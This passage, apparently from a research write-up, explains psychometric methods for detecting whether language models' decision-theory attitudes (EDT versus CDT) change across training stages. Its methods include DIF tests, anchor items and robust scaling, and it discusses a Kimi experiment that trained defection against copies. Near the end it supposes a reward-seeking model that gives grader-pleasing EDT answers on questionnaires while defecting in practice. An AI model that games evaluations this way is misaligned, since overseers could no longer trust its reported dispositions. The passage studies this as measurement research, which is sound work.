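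The 95% confidence interval for delta runs from about 0.8 to 4.1. With 20 checkpoints per stage instead of 80, it would run from about −0.8 to 5.7, so even an effect this large would be hard to distinguish from none.

The odds ratios in the two score groups are similar, at 0.33 and 0.38, so a single figure summarises them well. Suppose instead that the instruction-tuned checkpoints give 10 EDT and 30 CDT answers in the low group and 30 EDT and 10 CDT answers in the high group, while the reasoning-trained ones give 20 of each in both groups. The item no longer separates low scorers from high scorers, but the common odds ratio is 1 and delta is 0. The method misses non-uniform DIF when the effects in different score groups cancel.

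### Logistic regression and the likelihood-ratio test

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF:

log-odds of an EDT answer = β₀ + β₁ · score + β₂ · stage + β₃ · stage × score

The low group and the instruction-tuned stage are coded as 0, and the high group and the reasoning-trained stage as 1. The first set of counts then gives β₂ = 1.10 and β₃ = −0.12, so the stage matters by about the same amount in both groups. The second set gives β₂ = 1.10 and β₃ = −2.20, so the effect of the stage reverses in the high group. To test for either kind of DIF, the researcher compares this regression with one that contains only the score. For the second set, the likelihood-ratio statistic G² is 10.8, above the 5.99 needed for significance with two degrees of freedom.

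The regression can use the exact score instead of broad groups, and it can include other variables, such as model family. However, it depends on the matching score as much as the Mantel–Haenszel method does. If several of the other items have changed, checkpoints with equal scores no longer have equal dispositions.

The item response likelihood-ratio test replaces the observed score with θ. The researcher chooses anchor items, keeps their loadings and thresholds equal across stages, and fits the model twice, first with the studied item's loading and threshold also equal across stages and then with both free to differ. If G², which compares the two fits, is above 5.99, the item has DIF. The second fit also estimates the item's loading and threshold at each stage and the difference in average θ. This test allows for unequal loadings, but it needs enough checkpoints to estimate them and anchors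 that have not changed.

### Choosing anchor items

Wallin and Huang show the effect of a bad anchor in an example with five items of equal loading. At any given θ, the log-odds of the first three items are the same in both groups, while those of the fourth and fifth are 0.6 and 0.8 higher in the second group. Using the fifth item as the anchor fixes its change at 0. The resulting model fits the answers exactly as well as the true one, but the first three items appear to have fallen by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2, and the estimated difference in average θ is 0.8 too high.

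*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) reports a similar contrast in a real exam, comparing the difficulty of questions between two groups. Almost all the other questions seemed to differ when the first question was the anchor, but only three did with another anchoring. The analysis also used a rule that selects the anchor to make the differences as unequal as possible, so that a few items account for most of the change. This is reasonable if few items really changed, but the rule can't establish that only a few did.

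Researchers can choose anchor items by their content before looking at the answers. For a decision-theory questionnaire, good candidates would state the predictor's accuracy, use moderate prizes, and avoid references to helping, expert opinion or the names of theories. These features make an item less likely to change with training, though no published study has identified a decision-theory item that is stable across training stages. Adding anchors makes the link between stages more precise but increases the chance of including an item that has changed.

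Purification selects anchors from the data. The researcher starts with all the items, tests each one, removes those flagged for DIF from the matching set, and repeats until the set stops changing. The procedure is circular because the first round compares each item with a set that includes the changed items. In the earlier ten-item example, matching on all the items makes the three changed thresholds appear to fall by 0.7 instead of 1 and the seven stable ones appear to rise by 0.3. With a moderate number of checkpoints, the test may flag only the three changed items, and the second round will then correctly match on the seven stable ones. With a very large number, it may flag all ten and leave no anchors.

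Halpin (2022) notes in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* that purification stops controlling false positives when about a quarter or more of the items shift in the same direction. Wallin and Huang warn that even if the set of retained items stops changing, those items may not be invariant.

Both problems appeared when Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied how often 61 model configurations refused harmful requests in ten languages. After they had removed prompts that nearly all or almost none of the configurations refused, purification left no anchors at all. They instead chose the 40 prompts that differed least between English and the other languages, and tested this rule on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had changed:

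| Prompts with DIF | Changed anchors, shifts in both directions | Changed anchors, all shifts in one direction | Changed anchors, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 24–25% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 40% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 50% |

When half the prompts shifted in one direction, the rule did worse than choosing at random, because the changed prompts looked like the stable majority. Decision-theory items could easily shift this way, for example if instruction tuning makes cooperative-sounding answers more likely.

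Sometimes almost no item is stable. *Measurement bias in caregiver‐report of early childhood behavior problems across demographic factors* reports DIF in every item of a checklist of children's behaviour across the caregiver characteristics tested. The researchers therefore removed the items with the most DIF, which does not require any item to be perfectly invariant. The ranking of items by DIF still depends on how the researchers put the groups on one scale.

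### Robust scaling

Halpin's method does not require the researcher to choose anchors. It starts by fitting the item response model separately at each stage, with θ set to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 both times. If the log-odds are written as aθ + d, with the intercept d equal to −ab, each item gives its own estimate of how far the average disposition has moved:

Yᵢ = (dᵢ,after − dᵢ,before) / aᵢ,after

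The unchanged items should all give the same value, apart from estimation error, and the changed ones should stand out as outliers. Suppose the average disposition in the five-item example rose by 0.4, and every loading and the spread of θ stayed at 1. The five values are then 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2. Their mean is 0.68, but their median is 0.4.

The method starts from the median and calculates a weighted average. An item whose distance from the current estimate is u gets the weight

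(1 − (u/k)²)²

if u is less than a cut-off k, and a weight of 0 otherwise. An item halfway to the cut-off therefore gets a weight of 0.56. The cut-off depends on how precisely the model estimates each item, and Halpin sets it so that an unchanged item has a chosen probability, such as 5%, of getting no weight. The calculation repeats until the estimate settles. With precise data, the fourth and fifth items drop out and the estimate stays at 0.4.

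*Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) compares an estimate of this kind with one that weights all items equally. In the example, the difference is 0.68 − 0.40 = 0.28, which is how much the changed items would inflate the estimated rise in θ. A researcher can test this difference first, to see whether DIF matters to the comparison of averages, and then test items individually. Halpin's R package *robustDIF* (2026) runs both kinds of test on models fitted with the packages mirt and lavaan.

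Robust scaling can fail when half or more of the items have changed. If exactly half shift by the same amount, the data are equally consistent with that half being stable and the other half having shifted in the opposite direction. Halpin argues informally that no useful method can overcome this limit without outside information. The estimate may also become misleading before half the items have changed, because it is guaranteed only to stay within finite bounds.

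Small samples are a more immediate problem for language models. With one answer from each of 20 checkpoints per stage, the standard error of an item's shift is at least 0.63 on the log-odds scale. An item with a loading of 1 would have to shift by about 1.2 to be detected. The method would also need adapting for matched lineages, because Halpin developed it for two independent groups.

| Method | Inputs | Outputs | Main point of failure |
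|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | Answers to one item and a matching score | Common odds ratio and ETS delta | Opposite effects at low and high scores cancel |
| Logistic regression | The same, plus other variables if needed | Separate tests of uniform and non-uniform DIF | The matching score contains changed items |
| Likelihood-ratio test | Answers to the studied item and the anchors | G², and a and b at each stage | The anchors have changed |
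| Robust scaling | Item estimates from separate fits, with their uncertainty | Shift in average θ, and tests of each item and the whole questionnaire | Half or more of the items have changed |

### Testing 130 items

If a researcher tests all 130 DTBench attitude items at the 5% level and none has changed, the tests will flag 6.5 of them on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.9%.

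The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/130 = 0.00038. The item in the Mantel–Haenszel example has a p-value of 0.0027, so it would not be significant despite its large delta. It would be significant in a twelve-item short form, where the threshold is 0.0042. This is another reason to choose a small set of items in advance. Testing all 130 items between all three pairs of stages would take 390 tests and lower the threshold further.

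The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last p-value that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/130, and flags that p-value's item and all items before it. The example item would be flagged if at least eight items had p-values of 0.003 or less. This procedure suits a search for suspicious items, because a few false alarms among many real changes do little harm.

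When selecting anchors, however, the serious error is to miss a changed item, and a strict correction makes that more likely. A researcher can use uncorrected tests to exclude doubtful anchors and corrected tests to report which items changed. Either kind of test can still miss a change that is too small to detect with the available sample.

Other choices besides the correction can affect which items are flagged. Plessen, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function ceiling*, gave 35 questions about physical ability to 3,601 people in three countries and analysed the answers in 272 ways, varying the countries compared, the adjustment for age, the source of the item parameters and the criterion for flagging a question. Four questions showed DIF consistently, and the effect on total scores was negligible. A study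 of checkpoints could likewise report how often each item is flagged across reasonable analyses, instead of relying on one list.

### Stages whose scores barely overlap

Matching requires checkpoints with similar scores at both stages. Suppose all the instruction-tuned checkpoints give 2 to 5 EDT answers on the other eleven items, while all the reasoning-trained ones give 7 to 11. No score group contains checkpoints from both stages, so every product in the Mantel–Haenszel formula is zero and the odds ratio is undefined. If a few checkpoints from each stage score 6, the formula gives an odds ratio, but it is based only on those checkpoints.

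This happened to Zhang and colleagues when they checked their anchors. Refusal rates differed so much between languages that about 32% of the prompt-language combinations had no usable result. Nearly all the others fell into the "large" ETS category, whose cutoffs come from tests with much smaller differences between groups.

Logistic regression may still produce an estimate when the scores don't overlap, which makes the problem harder to notice. It extends the curve for instruction-tuned checkpoints to scores that none of them reached and compares it with the curve for reasoning-trained checkpoints. The item response test extrapolates in a similar way. If the true curve flattens at high scores, the flattening can appear as DIF in either method.

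Intermediate checkpoints from reasoning training, or model families that lean further towards EDT before that training, might fill the gap between the two stages' scores. Keeping only the checkpoints whose scores overlap is riskier because it selects the most EDT-leaning instruction-tuned checkpoints and the least EDT-leaning reasoning-trained ones. Some of these will have unusual scores by chance, so the two groups' true dispositions will differ more than their scores do. If nothing fills the gap, the researcher should report that the item can't be tested between those stages.

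### DIF in language model benchmarks

Three studies from 2026 looked for DIF or related patterns in benchmark answers. None compared training stages or used attitude items, but they give some idea of how common these patterns can be and how much they can matter.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 instruction-tuned models translated versions of two benchmarks. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. They then tested the remaining items against the English version with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. On average, they flagged 48.3% of the mathematics problems in MGSM and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions in Global MMLU. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. On flagged items, a model's chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points on average.

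The rankings of models changed much less than the individual items did. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the items based on their difficulty in one language and used them to rank unseen models. The rank correlation with the full benchmark in another language was typically 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for Global MMLU. However, a decision-theory study of training stages compares averages, which changed items can bias even when the rank correlation is high. If as many decision-theory items changed between stages as MGSM problems did between languages, robust scaling would be close to its limit.

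In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compared five model families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks with between 1,823 and 5,000 models each. They first adjusted for differences in ability along several dimensions. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items that differed least between families, while preserving each benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty. They selected the items using models from one set of publishers and ranked models from the others, so that no model was used for both.

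The full and reduced benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changing order. Among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, however, 31% to 47% reversed on four benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random selections of the same size. On the fifth, WinoGrande, about a third of these pairs reversed in both the reduced and random versions. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, and a check of the flagged items' content found no clear explanation for the differences.

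A decision-theory study should also use random selections as a control. Removing any six of twelve items can reverse the order of two similar checkpoints. If a difference between stages disappears when a researcher removes the flagged items, they should check how often it also disappears when they remove the same number of randomly chosen items.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, didn't define groups in advance. They placed 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, on a common two-dimensional map:

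log-odds of a correct answer = θₘ + βᵢ − distance(m, i)

Here θₘ is model m's overall performance and βᵢ is how easy question i is. For fixed θₘ and βᵢ, a model is more likely to answer a question correctly the closer it is to the question on the map. Within a task, questions with the correct answer "Yes" often clustered separately from those with the correct answer "No". In a task about who is lying, one model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, and another did the reverse.

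Luo and colleagues then estimated how much particular correct answers contributed to each model's score. Two models whose totals differed by 14 questions had ranked 396th and 344th. Without this contribution, they ranked 814th and 97th. In a separate test on 18 models, clustering by correct answer was stronger when the researchers scored option letters instead of full answer texts. Statistically adjusting the letter scores lowered their rank correlation with full-text scoring without letters from 0.98 to 0.90. For a decision-theory questionnaire, this is a reason to vary the response mode and option order during data collection instead of relying on a later correction.

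### When the grouping changes the scores themselves

Dhar and colleagues raise a more basic objection in an appendix to their own study. DIF tests compare groups at equal ability, but they argue that equal ability is ill-defined when the grouping itself changes overall performance. If a model scores 60% in English but 40% in Swahili, it is unclear whether to match it with another model that scores 40% in Swahili or one that scores 60%.

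Anchor items make it unnecessary to assume that ability is equal across languages. With sound anchors, we can separate an overall change from changes in particular items. The anchors here were chosen for their stable difficulty ranks, but a change that makes every item harder by the same amount leaves those ranks untouched. In that case, as with thresholds that all move together, we can't tell from the answers alone whether the models or the items changed.

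The objection is at least as serious for training stages. DIF tests allow for differences in average θ, but equal scores may mean different things at different stages. A base checkpoint might give seven EDT answers out of eleven because it responds almost at random, while a reasoning-trained one might give seven because it follows EDT except when an item mentions experts. Matching them on score would then compare checkpoints with different dispositions.

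A DIF test can still show that one item has changed relative to the others. If matched reasoning-trained checkpoints lend the nurse more often, the clinic item has moved towards EDT compared with the items in the matching score. The cause could be greater generosity, better comprehension or something else. A researcher can make the finding less dependent on one matching score by running the test twice, matching once on predictor items and once on abstract questions. If the clinic item is flagged only when the match uses predictor items, the predictor items may have changed instead.

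## Separating a changed disposition from better understanding and changed items

If the clinic item moves towards EDT relative to the others, the checkpoint may have become kinder, or it may have understood for the first time that the two copies always choose alike. The second possibility is harder to deal with, because there is good evidence that better understanding goes together with EDT answers, and it is debatable whether a change that comes from better understanding should count as a change of disposition.

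### Understanding and EDT answers rise together

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* dates the finding to December 2024, when Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models with higher scores on their decision-theory capability questions were more likely to take one box. So were models with higher scores on MMLU and Chatbot Arena, two measures of general ability. In 2026, DTBench's developers correlated newer models' preference against CDT with three other quantities:

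| Models | DTBench capability score | General ability (TextArena) | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 (flagship models) |
| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| All developers | 0.80 | – | – |

Judging by the squared correlations, capability accounts for 94% of the variation in attitude among Anthropic's models but only 30% among OpenAI's. Leaving out Anthropic's models lowers the overall correlation only from 0.80 to 0.78, so the pattern doesn't depend on them.

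The cause of the correlation between capability and attitudes is unknown. For Anthropic's flagships, release date and capability predict attitudes equally well, so anything that changed steadily from one release to the next would fit the data equally well. People have suggested more training on text from LessWrong, other developers' use of Claude's answers as training data, and reinforcement learning with several agents. The correlation was also found across different models, so it may not hold across the training stages of a single model.

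A duller explanation is that all models lean towards EDT to the same degree, and the stronger ones are better at working out which answer that is. Let c be the share of attitude questions that a model understands and π its EDT rate on those questions. If it guesses evenly between EDT and CDT on the rest, then

P(EDT answer) = cπ + (1 − c)/2

If π is 80% for every model, a model that understands 20% of the questions gives the EDT answer 56% of the time, and a model that understands 90% gives it 77% of the time. The attitude score rises by 21 percentage points even though π stays the same.

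Under this formula, better understanding can move a rate away from 50% but can't move it from one side of 50% to the other. A rise from 40% to 70% would therefore require a change in π, if guesses are split evenly. They may not be, because a weak model that recognises only the payoff table may repeat the textbook advice to defect, and its guesses would then lean towards CDT.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this explanation on groups of questions about the same scenario, some asking what EDT or CDT would recommend and others asking what the model itself would do. Their logistic regression had the form

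log-odds of an EDT answer = β₀ + β₁ · local capability + β₂ · general capability

where local capability is the model's score on the capability questions about that scenario. General capability still predicted attitudes after they had allowed for local capability. This counts against the idea that stronger models are merely better at reading each case.

The result is weaker than it looks, because a few multiple-choice questions measure understanding of a scenario poorly. Suppose attitudes depend only on true understanding of the scenario, which correlates with general capability at 0.8, and that half the variation in the local score is noise. A linear regression on standardized variables would give general capability a weight of 0.59 and the local score 0.37, even though general capability has no effect of its own. General capability gets the larger weight because it measures local understanding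 better than the local score does. More capability questions per scenario, or a factor model that estimates the noise, would make the test more convincing.

### A model with separate terms for disposition and capability

The one-factor formula can take a second latent variable, κ, for decision-theory capability:

log-oddsᵢⱼ = aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ) + cᵢκⱼ + uᵢⱼ

The capability questions determine κ, and cᵢ is the direct effect of capability on attitude item i. Capability may also affect the disposition itself, which a second equation expresses:

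θⱼ = μₛ + ρκⱼ + ζⱼ

Here μₛ is an average for the training stage and ζⱼ is the checkpoint-specific part of the disposition. A one-unit rise in κ raises the log-odds on item i by aᵢρ + cᵢ. If understanding makes a checkpoint more sympathetic to EDT in general, ρ captures the effect, which changes every item in proportion to its loading. An effect limited to one item, such as help with the arithmetic in the item about ten copies and a pot of money, is captured by that item's c.

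The answers alone cannot separate the two routes, because lowering ρ by 0.1 and raising every cᵢ by 0.1aᵢ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researcher therefore has to set cᵢ to zero for at least one item, on the grounds that every checkpoint in the study understands it. This is the same anchor problem as before, with understanding in place of training stage.

Writing very easy items is one way to justify setting c to zero. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, did this for four propensities, or behavioural tendencies, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Each question had three options. Two appealed to models with opposite biases, and the third was irrelevant or clearly worse, which lowered the scores of models that answered at random. Option C in the envelope item, taking only the note, serves the same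 purpose.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a different response model from the one here because their questions have right answers, and either too much or too little of a propensity can lead to a wrong answer. They model the probability of success as the product of two logistic curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit. When the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the usual one for capability. They predicted performance better from propensities and capabilities together than from either alone, which supports measuring both, although none of their four propensities concerns decision theory.

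### Whether to adjust for capability

Suppose reasoning training raises κ by one unit and the average disposition by 0.4, and 0.3 of that 0.4 comes through understanding. Adjusting for capability will give an estimated change in disposition of 0.1, while adjusting only for the direct effects on items will give 0.4.

The case for the full adjustment is clearest for a base model. Suppose a base model gives EDT answers half the time because it can't follow the questions, and its reasoning-trained descendant gives them 80% of the time. It would be misleading to say that training changed the model's view, because the base model didn't have one. Adjusting for capability removes differences of this kind.

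But people often change their minds because they understand an argument better. Someone who starts one-boxing after a course on Newcomb's problem has changed disposition, even though the change came from what they learned. Similarly, a checkpoint that cooperates with its copies because it now sees that their choices match will also cooperate outside the questionnaire. The 0.4 includes the effect of better understanding, so it is the useful figure for predicting how models will treat their copies. The 0.1 measures only whether training instilled a preference beyond what follows from understanding.

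Even for that narrower question, the adjustment can remove too little or too much. Noise in the capability score leaves some of the effect of understanding, as in the regression. If a training stage includes many essays that both explain decision theory and argue for one-boxing, capability and EDT agreement will rise together without one causing the other. The adjustment would then remove part of a preference that the checkpoint picked up from the essays.

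Reporting both figures is better than choosing one. It also helps to repeat the comparison using only scenarios where the checkpoint answers the capability questions correctly at both stages. A change on those scenarios can't come from learning to read them. If each scenario has two capability questions and a guess has a 40% chance of being right, a checkpoint that guesses will pass a scenario 16% of the time. Three or four questions would be safer.

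### How Kimi K2.6 learned to defect

The Kimi experiment is the best available test of what happens to answers to attitude questions when training pushes a model in a known direction. The experimenters trained a small set of added weights for 70 steps, until Kimi's behaviour stopped changing. Each step used 32 prompts, with 16 attempts per prompt. In one prompt, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, the model writes a haiku, and the points depend on whether it mentions a river. Every prompt described the other player as the same model reading the same text.

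Scoring attempts against the rest of their group favours defection in any prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact payoffs. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. If k of n attempts cooperate, a defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by

[k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S)] / (n − 1)

None of the terms can be negative in a prisoner's dilemma, so defecting always scores higher than cooperating. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for T, R, P and S, the difference is 17/15, or 1.13 points, for any k. It exceeds one point because no attempt plays against itself. If 14 of the 16 attempts cooperate, each defector scores 0.99 above the group average and each cooperator 0.14 below it. Once all 16 act alike, their scores are equal, so training reinforces neither action.

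Kimi's written reasoning shows that by the end of training it still noticed that the other stallholder was a copy of itself, but no longer treated the copy's likely choice as a reason to hold its price. In sample answers to the stallholder prompt from the first step and from halfway through training, it noticed that slashing the price was better whatever the other stall did, but held the price because it decided that an identical copy would match its choice. In a sample from the last step, it noted that the other stallholder was the same model, but dismissed this because the moves were simultaneous and its choice couldn't influence the other's.

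On DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing only with CDT. The net change is about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. These counts come from one answer per question, so some of the changes are due to chance, but chance alone would produce about as many in each direction. The probability that chance would produce a split this lopsided toward CDT is about five in a million.

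When asked directly for the correct decision theory, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. Its other answers were mostly FDT and related theories rather than EDT, so on this question it moved largely from FDT to CDT. This shift would appear as a move away from EDT on a one-dimensional score.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this. After training, Kimi answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, which means it could answer about 83% of them without guessing.

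A better rival explanation is that Kimi's beliefs about its copies changed. In some prompts a lone defector got 10 points instead of 2. EDT then recommends cooperating only if the copies choose alike more than 92% of the time, compared with 75% in the other games. Several prompts also stated that the other player's choice was not necessarily the same. Kimi could therefore have learned to defect while still following EDT, by becoming less confident that its copies would choose as it did. That would change its answers to questions about copies but not to questions about predictors with a stated accuracy. Seven of the 24 changed answers involved a predictor, so the change seems to go beyond beliefs about copies.

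### What the Kimi results say about invariance

After training, Kimi called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 0. LessWrong recommends cooperating in that dilemma, so a consistent respondent who calls cooperation irrational should also agree that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour there. Kimi still agreed with that statement in 0 of 20 attempts.

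A single shift in θ could explain both results only if the LessWrong item had an extreme threshold. A count of 0 out of 20 means the true rate is probably below 14%, or log-odds of −1.8. A rate of 90% is log-odds of 2.2, so the cooperation item moved by at least 4. If the LessWrong item had the same loading and also moved by 4, it would have had to start below about 0.3% to stay below 14%. This is possible, but Kimi's tendency to agree with the forum when a question names it is a simpler explanation.

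The experimenters investigated whether training had changed Kimi's opinion of the LessWrong forum. In an earlier training run, the reasoning behind one CDT answer to the DTBench question about the LessWrong survey had been openly scornful of the forum's users. But the finished model called those users systematically overconfident in only 58 of 100 attempts, compared with 80 before training. Claude Opus 5 compared passages without knowing which checkpoint had written them, and it found that CDT answers came with less favourable remarks about the forum than other answers did, both before and after training. Once the experimenters took the answer into account, training made little detectable difference to the remarks. Kimi seems to have criticised the forum because it was arguing for CDT, rather than argued for CDT because it disliked the forum.

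These results don't test invariance. With one model before and after training, the one-factor formula predicts that each item's log-odds will change by aᵢ(θ_after − θ_before). If the researcher doesn't know the loadings, any set of changes in the same direction fits perfectly, because a large change can mean a large loading. The LessWrong item would have a loading near zero. Estimating the loadings beforehand from a group of other models would make the prediction testable, and repeating the training on several models would show whether the same items change less each time. The experiment does show that rewarding acts can change stated opinions across several types of question, and that answers to at least one closely related question did not change with the others.

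### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Organisational psychologists had a similar problem when they surveyed employees before and after training programmes. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, quote a distinction that Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager drew in 1976. Alpha change is a change in the level of something measured on a constant scale. In beta change, respondents have recalibrated part of the scale. In gamma change, they have redefined what the questions are about.

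| Type | Change in the item response model | What it could mean for Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Average θ | It gives less weight to what its choice indicates about the copy |
| Beta | Thresholds | It calls acts "irrational" more readily |
| Gamma | Which items belong to which factor | It treats questions about copies as ordinary game theory, unrelated to questions about predictors |

Health researchers use the term "response shift" for the second and third types. In *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2015), changes in the sizes of the loadings form a further category, and a formula divides the change in an item's average into parts. In the notation used here, with average log-odds of aθ + d and an average θ of zero at the first stage, it is

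change = (d₂ − d₁) + (a₂ − a₁)θ₂ + a₁θ₂

Suppose an item has a loading of a = 1 and a threshold of d = −0.5 before training, and a = 1.5 and d = 0.1 after it, while the average disposition rises from 0 to 0.4. The log-odds for an average checkpoint then rise from −0.5 to 0.7, which raises its EDT rate from 38% to 67%. Of this 1.2 increase in log-odds, 0.6 comes from the threshold, 0.2 from the loading and 0.4 from the disposition. Attributing the whole increase to the disposition would overstate its contribution threefold.

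Verdam and colleagues applied the method to 485 cancer patients before and after the start of treatment. Physical health got worse overall, but patients reported fewer limitations with bathing and dressing than expected from their other answers. The method reliably separates real change from changed items only if most items kept their meaning. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* lists this assumption among the method's requirements and warns that a change in loadings can be mistaken for a change in residual variances, and vice versa.

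Other methods add questions to the survey. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, even though they said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected in 1979 that the participants had become stricter judges of themselves. They added a "then-test", which asks people after the programme to rate how they were before it, so that both ratings use the same standard.

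Schmitt and colleagues compared this approach with two others on 110 students who rated a course around the time of its first exam. The then-test and a series of factor models led to reasonably similar conclusions, but a method that asked students to describe an ideal course led to different ones. Because the methods can disagree, a study of checkpoints shouldn't rely on just one.

A checkpoint has no memory of its earlier answers, so a then-test makes little sense for it. Researchers can ask it to judge fixed cases instead. If Kimi's 18 out of 20 came partly from a looser use of "irrational", the trained checkpoint should also be more likely to call it irrational to buy a lottery ticket or refuse to walk under a ladder. Neither case involves copies, predictors or other players. If its answers to these cases stayed the same, recalibration would be a less likely explanation.

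Fixed cases can also reveal a shift that affects every attitude item equally, which no comparison among the attitude items can detect. But using them requires the further assumption that the checkpoint applies the word the same way to lottery tickets and to prisoner's dilemmas.

### Choices with consequences

Evidence from outside the questionnaire can help decide between these explanations. The most direct evidence would be choices that affect what the model gets. For example, two copies of a model could each have a token budget for finishing a task and the option to give up 100 tokens so that the other gains 200. No published study appears to have compared answers to a decision-theory questionnaire with choices that have real payoffs across training stages. In the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, the payoffs existed only in the prompt.

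Their design is still useful because it varied the stated similarity between the players in small steps. Where a model switches to cooperating indicates how much weight it gives to the correlation, and how sharply it switches indicates how consistently it applies its reasoning. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly. GPT-4o mixed both acts at every level and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose, which looks more like weak understanding than a view halfway between EDT and CDT. GPT 5.4 mini never switched, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker beyond its control, as CDT does. Average cooperation rates could be the same for GPT-4o's pattern and a sharp switch at 50% similarity.

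Even this measure can reflect something other than decision theory. Kundu and colleagues also calculated similarity scores from the models' answers to benchmarks on subjects such as science and moral dilemmas. The choice of benchmark made little or no difference to cooperation, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. A model that weighed the evidence about its copy should respond differently depending on where the score came from.

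There is also reason to expect a model's questionnaire answers to differ from its behavior. The fullest evidence is Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote questionnaire items about habits that matter for language models, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers, then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts and had 151 people rate some of them for the same traits.

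The correlation between what models reported about themselves and how people rated them averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The ratings were reliable enough to detect correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

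The gap may be smaller for decision theory, because a choice between two acts needs no rater. But the study gives a reason not to use another language model to validate the questionnaire. On one trait, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models and only 0.18 with ratings by people. Contreras compared different models rather than training stages, so his results don't show whether the gap grows or shrinks during training.

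Mallen's *Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory* (2026) gives a more specific reason to expect a gap. As Anthropic summarizes it, many reinforcement learning algorithms select actions that cause the model to get high reward, which might lead the model to adopt CDT. Bell and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 for agents that learn the value of each act from experience. When the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its act, as it does when a predictor is involved, such agents can settle only on policies characteristic of CDT, provided they explore enough.

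These arguments are about how a model acts, and a model that acts on CDT could still endorse EDT. Suppose a reward-seeking model expects graders to prefer the EDT answer to a question about Newcomb's problem. Giving that answer would cause a higher reward, so a model that follows CDT would endorse EDT. The questionnaire would then record a strong leaning towards EDT, even though the model would defect against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

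Kimi is some evidence against such a clean separation, because its opinions shifted to match the actions it was rewarded for. But nobody graded its opinions during that training. A better test would reward EDT answers to written questions and defection in the games at the same time, then check whether the model gave EDT answers while still defecting in the games.

### Items and training with a known effect

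Researchers can make the questionnaire more informative by varying the payoffs so that different questions detect biases of different strengths. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

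The same idea works for predictor items. Suppose a respondent gives weight w to EDT's valuation and 1 − w to CDT's. With M dollars possibly in the envelope, a note worth T beside it and a predictor that is right with probability p, the respondent takes only the envelope when

w > T / ((2p − 1)M)

In the original envelope item, with $600, a $20 note and 95% accuracy, the cut-off is 3.7%, so someone 90% convinced of CDT would still count as an EDT respondent. With $100 in the envelope the cut-off rises to 22%, and with $44 to about 50%. In a series of such items, the payoffs set the thresholds, so they don't have to be estimated from the data. A checkpoint whose leaning has changed should switch at a different prize, while one that doesn't understand the item should hardly react to the prize. This assumes that respondents weigh the two theories in this way, and a follower of a single theory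 may not.

In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked weights of this kind through training. They used a cognitive model of polite speech, in which a speaker balances being informative against sparing someone's feelings, and fitted it to successive checkpoints in eight training runs. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. A decision-theory study that tests only the first and last checkpoints could miss when the change occurred and what else changed with it.

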